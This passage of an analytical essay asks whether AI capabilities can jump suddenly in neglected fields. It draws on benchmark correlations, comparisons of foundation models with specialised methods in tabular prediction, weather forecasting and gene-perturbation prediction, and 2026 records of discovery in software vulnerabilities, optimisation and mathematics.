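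A low correlation does not prove that developers neglected a field, since two heavily funded fields could improve at different times. The published correlations do, however, rule out the possibility that new models improve only in the fields that interest their developers and not in the others that people test.

### Deep and contingent worlds

The distinction between "deep" and "contingent" worlds comes from Burnham. In the deep world, one ability governs every task, and a developer can improve only that ability. In the contingent world, a developer has to do unrelated work to improve each ability, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things.

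AI has been both narrow and general at different times. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models overtook specialised programs at many language tasks just by learning to predict ordinary web text.

In a deep world the transfer share is close to one, and the exhaustion claim is roughly right. The share is close to zero in a fully contingent world, so whether a field can still jump depends on whether anyone has been paying to improve performance in it. Burnham thinks developers could keep nearly all benchmarks rising there with enough money, data and computing power, but that "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for".

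He counts the Claude component as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had focused on agentic coding. If a single ability governed both coding and advanced mathematics, its models should also have been exceptional at mathematics, but they were not. The inference is weak, as he acknowledges. The component is barely distinguishable from noise, and it describes models from 2024 and 2025. It is also compatible with a fairly high transfer share. If coding skill carried over to mathematics at 80%, a company that focused on coding would still be somewhat behind rivals that worked on both.

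An intermediate possibility is that AI systems rely on a large collection of skills, such as reading a table, keeping track of a goal or checking a calculation, and that different fields share some of them. A field's transfer share would then depend on how many of its skills also appear in the fields that developers train for. Training on spreadsheets and programming might supply most of the skills needed for accounting, but very few of those needed to judge the ripeness of fruit by touch. This idea has a parallel in research on human intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single component usually explains 40 to 60% of the variation, about as much as in Burnham's data. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a general intelligence. Later theorists, whose work Krakauer reviews, showed that the same correlations arise if each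 test draws on many small processes and different tests share some of them.

### What developers pay for training in single industries

Burnham suggests that spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence for the contingent world than the scores are. Developers have been buying *reinforcement learning environments*, simulated workplaces in which a model attempts tasks and a program grades the results. Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people who build or use them. Mathematics and coding came first, but office work was growing quickly. Examples include copies of Excel, Salesforce's customer database and the Bloomberg terminal that financial traders use. A model might have to use the imitation terminal to find the five-year growth rate of each company on a list, and the grader checks its answers against the correct figures.

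The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. Nobody would need to build an imitation of a trader's terminal if skill at programming and mathematics carried over fully to using a real one, so the spending is evidence that the transfer share for office work was below one. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other capabilities.

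Developers' purchases of office tasks are weaker evidence for a share near zero. Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of tasks that a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Developers may buy office tasks because they have used up the easier sources and expect the skills to carry over widely. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should build on common skills, which makes sense only if some transfer occurs. Environments are cheap compared with computing. OpenAI expected to spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. With a budget like that, a developer would buy an environment even for a small improvement in an important industry.

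The prices also bear on the exhaustion claim because they could leave some fields neglected. An accurate copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000, and tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, so a copy with 500 tasks would cost between $400,000 and $1.3 million. Training on those tasks would add about $1.2 million in computing, based on an estimate of $2,400 per task from Mechanize, a company that builds environments. The total is trivial for finance or law, where the customers are rich, but large for a branch of archaeology or the repair of old machinery. Another founder said that laboratories concentrate on what is valuable and quantifiable. In a mostly contingent world, the remaining neglected fields would be the ones with little revenue or no easy way to grade the work. Some of them could leap ahead if a sponsor spent a few million dollars.

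### A four-axis model that includes people

A single scale works much less well when people take the same tests as AI models. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI but close to random guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse, so no single ordering of difficulty can fit both. A September 2026 extension of the Epoch index therefore rates each test-taker on four abilities instead of one. Its test-takers include nine groups of people, ranging from average adults and strong high-school students to committees of experts.

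Each benchmark in this model has four positive weights for how much its score depends on each ability. To predict a score, the model multiplies each of the test-taker's abilities by its weight, adds the results, subtracts the benchmark's difficulty and passes the difference through an S-shaped curve. The curve starts at the score that guessing would produce, such as 25% for questions with four options. Because the abilities are added, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The model gives a range of plausible values for each ability rather than a single estimate.

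The benchmarks that depend most heavily on each ability suggest what the four axes represent:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | AI compared with people, late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably ahead of the average person, behind experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, hard mathematics | Ahead of every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Freelance projects, long software tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
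| Older question-answering | Reading and general-knowledge tests | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on recent models |

The models' lead over people in science probably reflects breadth of knowledge more than the ability to do research. On one chemistry test, the best model scored 81% and people with chemistry doctorates scored 43%, but a chemist's job isn't to answer questions from across the whole field. People appear to lead on the older question-answering tests, but those scores come from models released by mid-2024.

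The four-axis version predicted held-out scores far better than a one-axis version did. Part of the improvement may come from adding people, whose strengths differ so much from those of AI models. The data are also sparse. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes, so the builders had to require that experts be at least as good as generalists at everything, and to nudge the statistical model towards treating each new release in a family, such as GPT or Claude Opus, as better than the one before.

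Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence but were about to pass every human group in agentic work. In all ten runs, AI was strong in science and weaker at visual puzzles, but how it compares with people at long practical tasks is much less certain.

For the exhaustion claim, the four axes show that general progress has been uneven, which fits a transfer share below one in some areas. But people may be ahead in a field because researchers worked hard on it and found existing methods insufficient, not because it was neglected, and in that case those methods would not produce a catch-up jump. AI may also beat every expert in a field while performing far below what existing methods could achieve, as computer chess programs did for years after they overtook the world champion.

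### Who chooses the tests

All these studies depend on which tests exist. Epoch AI tries to collect benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. These are sensible criteria for tracking AI, but benchmarks in a neglected field will often lack economic value and wide use. Test builders also know what current models can do and design questions to separate the next few models from one another. Developers then train towards well-known tests.

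The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes how the choice of benchmarks can skew an index of general ability. If people add many hard coding benchmarks to the index, a model that is strong at coding will appear to gain general ability. The essay suggests that a similar shift towards reasoning tests explains part of an apparent acceleration in 2024. Its author also expects the general factor to be much weaker if AI models took human intelligence tests or people took AI benchmarks. On this view, the index partly reflects how similar language models are to one another and how similar their tests are.

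Selection can also work in the other direction. Burnham points out that tests on which the best models do badly tend to attract attention, so published benchmarks may exaggerate weaknesses. But a well-known weakness soon stops being evidence of neglect, because developers have a reason to train for it.

These studies cover only fields that have benchmarks. If scores on the 41 benchmarks that Epoch AI now combines all rose together, every correlation and component in these studies would be the same whether performance in an untested field also rose or stayed flat.

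As a remedy, Burnham proposes testing models on something unusual that developers have not trained for. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) comes close to such a test. Models have to find the single best move in each of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI keeps the game's identity, the prompts and the models' answers secret so that nobody can prepare. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at these puzzles, although developers probably never trained for the game. It also reports that models rebuild large software packages nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones.

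These results are better evidence of transfer than any correlation, because models improved without much work aimed at these tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a fully contingent world. But both tests resemble tasks that developers do train for. A rare programming language shares most of its logic with common ones, and a board-game puzzle has a definite right answer, like the checkable tasks used in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI still considers it an open question how far skills transfer to less similar tasks, especially ones that are hard to grade.

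The secret game could also help estimate the transfer share, because Epoch AI runs a very similar benchmark of chess puzzles. If developers began training specifically for chess puzzles while the other game stayed secret, dividing the gain on the secret game by the gain on chess puzzles would give a rough transfer share between two closely related fields. The same comparison in nursing or plumbing would be more informative about the exhaustion claim, but it would need a hidden test of work that is expensive to grade.

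## Direct comparisons of foundation models with specialised methods

Benchmark statistics mostly compare general models with one another, so they can't show whether performance in a field is far below what existing methods could achieve. Better evidence comes from tasks where researchers have compared a foundation model with a method that specialists built for the task. Such comparisons exist for prediction from tables, weather forecasting and predicting the effects of switching genes on or off. The main foundation models in these comparisons were all field-specific rather than general language models, and they did well on tables and weather but badly on genes.

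### Prediction from tables

For about 20 years, the best programs for predicting one column of a table from the others were gradient-boosted decision trees, such as CatBoost and XGBoost. A hospital could use one to predict from test results which new patients will return within a month, after training it on the records of earlier patients. These programs build many small flow charts of yes-or-no questions, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. Neural networks usually did worse, partly because numbers have no fixed meaning across tables. A word means much the same thing in different documents, but 7.4 may be an acidity reading in one table and an interest rate in another.

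Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, got around this problem with artificial data. To make each training table, their software draws a random network of causes and effects, feeds random numbers through it and records the values at some points as columns. It then hides part of one column. The team made about 100 million such tables and trained a transformer, called TabPFN, to fill in the hidden values. TabPFN can then fill in missing entries in a real table without further training.

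The test covered 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and the rival programs had up to four hours of tuning. Hollmann and colleagues rescaled the scores on each dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. On the 29 datasets that required predicting a category, tuned TabPFN averaged 0.952, while CatBoost, its strongest single rival, averaged 0.822. On the 28 that required predicting a number, TabPFN averaged 0.968 and CatBoost 0.875. When predicting categories without tuning, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average and still beat every rival that had been tuned for four hours.

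The rescaling may make these margins look larger than they are. Suppose the worst method on a dataset ranks a random positive case above a random negative one 80% of the time, and the best does so 84% of the time. A lead of 0.13 on the rescaled measure then equals about half a percentage point. It is easier to interpret the team's finding that TabPFN did about as well with half of the training rows as CatBoost did with all of them at its default settings.

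This result counts against the exhaustion claim. Banks, hospitals and laboratories all make predictions from tables of data, so the field had plenty of attention, and the transformer dates from 2017. Training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards, which many university groups could have afforded. Yet a sizeable improvement was still available in January 2025, two years after ChatGPT's release. A defender of the claim can reply that TabPFN needed new ideas, namely the generator of artificial tables and a network that processes tables by column as well as by row. A preliminary version had already demonstrated the principle on datasets a fiftieth of the size. Like AlphaGo, TabPFN combined a borrowed method with a new design.

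Hollmann and colleagues themselves expect tree methods to outperform TabPFN on larger datasets and on quantities that change abruptly. A later version, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5*, accepts up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns, but some datasets are far larger. *A systematic evaluation of in-context learning in large language models* (2026) tests whether general language models can classify antibodies from examples in the prompt. It compares them with TabPFN on all but one task, which has 813,878 training examples.

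Tabular foundation models may have no lead over older methods in medicine. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) found that the older methods did equally well. Predicting which patients will return to hospital is a separate field with its own measure, and a model can improve the average over 57 datasets without improving on that measure.

A general model that can run code can apply TabPFN or CatBoost to the user's table, so it doesn't have to compete with them. New methods should therefore spread quickly, but someone still has to invent them.

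### Weather forecasting

Weather centres forecast by simulating the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers. Researchers had tried neural networks on weather problems since the 1990s, but none could replace a full simulation until Pangu-Weather in 2023. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) introduced Aurora in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*. They trained it on more than a million hours of weather records and simulations, then *fine-tuned* it for each forecasting task by training it further on a smaller dataset. They compared it mainly with the physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

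| Forecast | Existing system | Share of targets on which Aurora did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, up to 10 days | ECMWF's high-resolution physical model | 92% |
| Ocean waves, up to 10 days | ECMWF's wave model | 86% |
| Air pollution, up to 5 days | A simulation of atmospheric chemistry | 74% |
| Tropical cyclone tracks, up to 5 days | Official forecasts from seven centres | 100% |

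In the ordinary weather forecast, Aurora's error was at best 24% below the physical model's, and the physical model was often better at the shortest lead times (how far ahead the forecast looks). Aurora's cyclone tracks in the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific were 20 to 25% more accurate than the official forecasts at two to five days. On a coarser grid, Aurora also outperformed GraphCast, a network Google DeepMind built only for weather, on more than 91% of targets, where a target is one combination of a quantity (such as wind speed), a height and a lead time. That percentage doesn't show how large the improvements were.

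The pollution and wave forecasts come closest to catch-up jumps. Bodnar and colleagues knew of no earlier AI system that had attempted either task at this scale, and a small team needed only four to eight weeks for each. So as late as 2024, nobody had seriously tried existing AI methods in some important fields where they could match or beat the best available system. How sudden the improvement was depends on the measure. Aurora matched or beat the simulation's accuracy on about three quarters of pollution targets, which is a modest gain, but it was about 50,000 times as fast.

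The team could work this fast because decades of research on physical forecasting had already produced the data. Much of it was *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physical model, so Aurora learned partly from the kind of system it later outperformed. The pollution records were short and uneven, but the broader weather data made up for much of that. Fine-tuning the pretrained network gave results 54% better on average than training one from scratch.

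Google's WeatherNext 3 is a more recent example of what extra data can do. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with its predecessor, which came out a little over a year earlier. For conditions higher up in the atmosphere, the error fell by roughly 5%. The new model was also trained on readings from individual weather stations, and its error for temperature near the ground fell by up to 30%, even at stations kept out of training. It is larger too, but size probably doesn't explain most of the difference between 5% and 30%, because a larger model should also have helped higher up. Finer resolution explains some of the difference, and so does the fact that the older model was never trained to predict station readings.

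Rasp and colleagues equate the 5% gain with about six more hours of useful forecast. They cite a historical rate of one extra day per decade, so six hours equals two and a half years of past progress. Subtracting the time that had passed leaves a jump of a bit over one year, well below the four or five years in chess.

Other forecasters have taken up the same approach. ECMWF now runs its own AI model. In a six-week trial in July and August 2026, WeatherNext 3 beat that model by about 10% on upper-air conditions in the first week of the forecast. Microsoft reports that Aurora 1.5 beats ECMWF's physical *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes, on 88.9% of targets. The US National Hurricane Center began using a Google DeepMind model in 2025. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October 2026 this model correctly predicted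 that Hurricane Isaias would head for the Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed to Louisiana.

Google makes Gemini, a general model, yet it trains WeatherNext separately on weather data. It would have less reason to do this if a general model could forecast equally well. This is only indirect evidence against the premise that general models reach every field, because cost may be part of the reason. A global forecast contains an enormous number of values, and a small dedicated network can produce them with little computation.

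### Record-breaking weather and the choice of measure

Whether AI has caught up in forecasting extremes depends on how the forecasts are scored. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three networks with ECMWF's high-resolution physical model on forecasts of temperature and wind one to ten days ahead throughout 2022. They counted an event as a record if it went beyond anything seen at that place in that month between 1979 and 2017. The results for heat records were as follows.

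| Model | Records missed | False alarms, as a share of predicted records | Records predicted for each one that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physical model | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

The networks predict too few records because their training rewards a small average error. Suppose there is a 20% chance of 42 °C tomorrow and an 80% chance of 36 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 37.2 °C, which is well below the record. The physical model instead simulates one possible outcome, so it sometimes forecasts 42 °C, though most of those forecasts are wrong.

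The physical model generally comes first when only the occasions when a record fell are scored, because its false alarms aren't counted. That measure would also reward a forecaster who predicted a record every day. Biegert and colleagues tried another measure that counts false alarms. At longer lead times, the physical model came last on it and Aurora usually came first. This measure isn't neutral either, since it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. When the researchers separated the information in each forecast from its bias towards too many or too few records, the models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind.

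AI ensembles do better on records than single AI forecasts. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), their average forecasts missed record temperatures by 1.4 to 2.9 °C, depending on the lead time, while ECMWF's physical ensemble missed them by 2.8 to 4.1 °C. This comparison used only the occasions when a record was broken, the kind of scoring that had favoured the single physical forecast. But a standard statistical correction of the physical ensemble did about as well as the AI models. Someone who compared AI only with the raw physical forecast might therefore credit deep learning with a large advance, even though a much simpler method could deliver a similar gain.

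### The effects of switching genes on or off

Biologists can switch a chosen gene on or off in living cells and measure how the activity of the other genes changes. Some 20,000 genes make about 200 million pairs, too many to test, so a program that predicted the outcomes would save a lot of laboratory work. Several groups have tried to build one the way language models are built, by training networks such as scGPT and scFoundation on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells.

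Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five of these foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple rivals. The first dataset came from cells in which experimenters had boosted 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then had to predict the results for the other 62 pairs. One rival always predicted no change. The other simply added the two separate effects together:

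predicted activity = activity with A boosted + activity with B boosted − activity with neither.

If boosting gene A raises a third gene's activity from 5 to 6 (on a logarithmic scale) and boosting gene B raises it from 5 to 7, simple addition predicts 8 for boosting both. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues scored each method by the distance between its predictions and the measurements for the 1,000 most active genes. Every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error than simple addition, even though addition used no data on pairs.

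No model was better at finding *genetic interactions* than a baseline that predicts no change. In a genetic interaction, two changes together have an effect that their separate effects don't suggest. Adding the separate effects can't predict it, so a deep model ought to have an advantage. The data contained 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a boosted pair of genes and a measured gene. In a further test, the models predicted the effects of switching off genes that were never switched off in the training data, and none consistently beat the average of the training results.

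Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check the study's code, so misuse of the models probably does not explain the results. Their four datasets all came from cancer cell lines, which limits how far the finding generalises, but other groups have found much the same on other data. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), from the drug company Pfizer, describes a simple method that beat the best deep-learning models. In *Systema* (2025), averages of earlier results did about as well as scGPT and two other models across ten datasets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a related task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known stimulus.

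Researchers still disagree about which measure to use. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, cites several newer comparisons in which foundation models do better on other measures, and concludes that "the jury is still out". The choice matters partly because cells may react similarly to many different gene changes. If so, a program that always predicts the average reaction could score well on the usual measures without using any information about the particular gene. Those measures could then hide real progress by a model that had learned something about individual genes.

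### Neglected fields and fields short of data

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested how changing the data affected a simple method. They gave a linear model, which predicts by multiplying and adding, numerical descriptions of genes from various sources. Descriptions from networks trained on large collections of ordinary cells helped only a little. Descriptions from a large experiment in which biologists had switched genes off in a different cell line helped much more. With these, the linear model consistently beat everything else in the test of unfamiliar genes.

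The difference has a plausible explanation. Measurements of undisturbed cells show which genes tend to be active together, but two genes may be active together because a third controls both. Data from millions of undisturbed cells may therefore be less useful for predicting what happens when a gene is switched off than a few thousand well-chosen experiments that switch genes off.

This field has had plenty of attention and still lags, at least partly because it lacks the right data. In a *field short of data*, many capable groups may already have applied the best methods and got as much as they could from the data available. A *neglected field*, by contrast, has usable data and suitable methods that nobody has put together, as with global pollution forecasts before Aurora.

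General models learn something about genes from biology papers. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) includes a comparison method that uses ChatGPT to process written descriptions of genes and then predicts gene activity from the results. A language model used this way can supply information that biologists have already written down, but not measurements that nobody has made.

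A field short of data can satisfy all three premises of the exhaustion claim and still jump, as in the earlier example of the chemical-plant simulator. If several laboratories pooled the results of millions of gene-switching experiments, accuracy might rise sharply with a linear model or a familiar kind of transformer. However, the descriptions that helped the linear model worked best for genes that behaved similarly in both cell lines, so the laboratories might have to repeat their experiments in many cell types, which would slow progress.

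How abruptly a shortage ends depends on where the data come from. Hollmann and colleagues could generate 100 million tables on a computer, so prediction from tables improved as soon as they had a good generator. Laboratory results and weather observations accumulate over years, and outsiders can see this happening. But once a field has enough data, it can become neglected if available methods are not applied to it. Researchers described ERA5, a reanalysis on which many weather networks train, in 2020, when transformers were already well known. Pangu-Weather followed in 2023. Weather forecasting may therefore have been neglected in this sense for up to three years, although thousands of scientists worked on it.

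A team can check for a data shortage before any jump occurs by training the same model on a quarter, a half and then all of the available data. If the error is still falling steeply at the end, more data of that kind would probably help. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the method has reached its limit, that the data are of the wrong kind, as with the undisturbed cells, or that the measure rewards predicting the average and can't detect anything better.

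## Records of discovery in 2026

Benchmarks and head-to-head comparisons mostly test AI on tasks with known answers. Records of discovery cover what a whole field finds out, so they can show whether any field sped up suddenly after general models came into wide use. They include only results that are new to everyone, so an AI system that improves from useless to almost as good as the experts may add nothing to them. Once it passes the experts, the number of recorded discoveries can jump even if the system has been improving steadily.

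### METR's search for changes of slope

In August 2026 METR, a research group that tests the abilities of AI systems, gathered all the discovery records it could find. Its note *How much has discovery accelerated?* plots each record over time and looks for a change of slope around January 2026, when METR thought the effects of AI might become visible. METR mainly counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI, so the totals include discoveries by people who worked faster with AI's help. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

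METR found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities and a probable one in mathematics. It found no clear acceleration in optimisation, which here means making algorithms faster or stronger.

### Software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into or disrupt a system. When developers confirm one, they usually publish it under a catalogue number, so vulnerabilities are fairly easy to count. The last column below is calculated as if the pace up to the given date continued for the rest of 2026.

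| Software | All of 2025 | 2026, up to the date given | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data over networks) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | about 8 times |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | about 11 times |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | about 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | about 2.5 times |

AI's share of this work is hard to determine. METR could confirm that AI found 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws, and 15 of the 36 cURL flaws showed some sign of AI involvement. The share was 11% at Firefox and 1.3% at Microsoft. The Microsoft figure is probably far too low, because the company told customers in July to expect more fixes as AI helped defenders find more problems.

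Some of the extra flaws were rated above the lowest severity. cURL had two such flaws in 2025 and 14 in the first half of 2026, although most of its flaws with signs of AI involvement were in the lowest class. VulnCheck, a security company, reported that the number of catalogued flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to exploit rose by only 10%. Exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, so the number of exploited flaws may still catch up.

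There can be a lot of code that few security experts have read closely, even though security is a crowded field by most measures, with a large, well-funded industry. People look for flaws one program at a time, and small teams maintain both cURL and OpenSSL. In that sense, some of the rise looks like catching up.

In the same months, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model for this work. Its engineers gave the model a short prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability in a program. Some with no security training left it running overnight and found a working attack in the morning. In April, Anthropic also promised up to $100 million worth of free use of the model for finding and fixing flaws. Because the better model and the extra spending arrived together, counting vulnerabilities doesn't separate their effects.

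### Chess engines and other flat records

METR's seven optimisation records looked quite different. One was for Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers improve. Each new version plays 20,000 games against a fixed opponent on the same machine, so the record reflects only improvements in the software. Stockfish gained about 675 Elo points between 2013 and 2026, around 50 a year, with no sign of a change in 2026. By then its developers had credited a language model with only one accepted change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

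Integer programming is the problem of choosing whole-number quantities, such as how many crews to send to each airport, that meet a set of constraints at the lowest cost. Gurobi, which sells software for it, reruns each release on the same problems and machine. Its releases from 2022 to 2025 were faster than their predecessors by 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%. These gains are smaller than in the past. Grace reported in 2013 that some integer programming algorithms had roughly doubled in speed each year. Gurobi's series has one point a year, so it can't yet show any gain from 2026. MIPLIB, a public library of hard integer programs, shows no acceleration either. Its largest waves of improved solutions came in late 2019 and early 2020.

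AI set records in a contest to train a small image-recognition network as fast as possible. The company Hiverge used its AI system to cut the best time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. People had made improvements of that size before, so the overall trend did not change. In a similar contest for training a small language model, AI had made five credited contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress.

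METR found this puzzling. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported beating the best known result on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing. If records are that easy to beat, the long-running ones should have started to improve too. One possible explanation is that researchers demonstrating a new tool can choose problems that few people have worked on, where the best known result may be easy to beat. Stockfish's developers have been testing improvements for more than a decade, so fewer easy ones remain. If that is the reason, the contrast fits catch-up in fields with little earlier work, but METR did not compare how much work had already gone into each problem.

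### METR's four explanations

METR lists four possible reasons discovery sped up in some fields but not in others, and each affects the exhaustion claim differently.

People may have spent far more on running AI in some fields than in others. If somebody has spent $100 million on finding vulnerabilities and hardly anyone has paid to run models on chess software, the flat record in chess software is weak evidence of what the models could do there. Such a field would be neglected even though anyone could use the models, and progress there might jump as soon as someone funded the work.

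The models may also be worse at some kinds of discovery. METR suggests that this could come from how much developers spent on training for each field, or from the nature of the task. If the cause is training, the field has a low transfer share, and training aimed at it could produce a jump. If the cause is the task itself, existing methods offer no quick gain, and the weakness does not count against the exhaustion claim.

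Companies may also be keeping some discoveries secret. METR thinks this is plausible for AI training methods, where a discovery is worth a lot to its owner. It adds that Anthropic deliberately limited how much its public model Claude Fable 5 would help with building advanced language models, so outsiders may not be able to reproduce what happens inside the company.

Finally, some records may be too poor to show an acceleration. It is much easier to count numbered vulnerabilities than new ideas in biology.

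These explanations fit some records better than others. Secrecy and bad data can't easily explain Stockfish's flat line, because its code is public and its test is very precise. The remaining explanations are spending and difficulty, but METR has no figures on how much anyone spent on using AI to improve Stockfish. In the contest for training language models, difficulty looks more likely, because the AI researcher Jerry Tworek observed that people had already used a great deal of AI on it with little result.

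### Mathematics before and after October

METR looked at lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance and found three results that AI had helped to obtain in 2026. One was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, from a list of 18 problems that Stephen Smale published in 1998. The other two settled one problem and half of another on Ben Green's list of 100, of which people had been solving slightly fewer than two a year. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration.

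The questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind gave a longer but less reliable record. Solutions seemed to speed up in 2026, but they had already sped up in 2024, for reasons METR could not explain. Thomas Bloom keeps the standard online list of these questions. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years before the list was updated.

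Much stronger evidence came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it got a publishable result on roughly 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems, or about 6% of all the problems posed (about 234), and settle special cases of another 27%. Of the results, 42% have a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Of the proofs without a complete Lean version, OpenAI later withdrew three and repaired 14.

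The results covered most broad areas of mathematics. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science alone. One of the number theory papers shows that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no procedure can do this for whole-number solutions, but the question for fractions had remained open.

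*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and takes the top 100, which avoids the problem of a company choosing its own list. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 of these problems were resolved, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. They include the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's Claude models.

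At the earlier rate, 32 solutions would have taken more than 34 years. They took half a year, so the jump is at least 33 years of past progress, several times the estimates for Go. The figure depends on a small number of earlier solutions, and ranking problems by mentions could understate the earlier rate, because a problem solved in 1995 had less time to collect mentions. Even if the true earlier rate was three times as high, the jump would still be over ten years.

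### The matrix multiplication record

The record for matrix multiplication was one of METR's flat records in August, but then moved sharply. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and many calculations in science and AI consist largely of multiplying matrices. The record is an exponent that describes how the number of operations grows with the width of the matrices. With the schoolbook method the exponent is 3, so doubling the width of two large square matrices multiplies the number of operations by 2³, or 8. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and others reached 2.3755 by 1990. Six further improvements between 2010 and 2024 lowered it only to 2.3713.

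On 2 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. With this bound, doubling the width of the matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, down from about 5.2. The proof uses a theory of Strassen's and connects matrix multiplication to polynomial multiplication. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, soon gave a separate and more concrete proof of the same bound. It packs many polynomial multiplications into fewer, using only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, and repeats the packing to increase the saving. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, turned the original argument into an algorithm.

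The size of this jump depends heavily on which past period is used to estimate the rate of progress. At the rate from 2010 to 2024, the fall from 2.3713 to 2.25 would have taken about 700 years. At the average rate since 1969, it would have taken about 15 years, so the jump is about 13 years after subtracting the two that had passed. Both estimates exceed the ten years that AI Impacts uses as its threshold for a large jump.

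More work on the *laser method*, the family of techniques behind the recent records, would not have achieved this. *Matrix Multiplication*, a page in an online catalogue of open problems, explains that researchers had already proved that even broad generalisations of the method can't get the exponent below about 2.3078. The field needed a new approach, and decades of expert work on the best-known one had not supplied it. Experts had worked on multiplying matrices with fewer operations for more than 50 years, so the field was not neglected if it is defined by its task. A defender of the exhaustion claim could call the new approach neglected, but the task is a better way to define a field.

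On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page paper arguing that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. If the proof holds, nobody can improve this record further. Many experts had expected the value to be 2. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, points out that this changes nothing in practical computing, because the exponent only describes how the number of operations grows for enormous matrices. METR's other flat records measure software that people use, so this jump does not mean that they will jump soon too. But a flat record is weak evidence that no jump is coming, since METR's data ran to the middle of August and the matrix multiplication record fell less than two months later.

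### Low effort or better models in mathematics

Although mathematics has thousands of professional researchers, AI performance in the field might have been neglected if few people had seriously tried to use AI on open problems. Alternatively, people may have tried, but models became good enough only in 2026.

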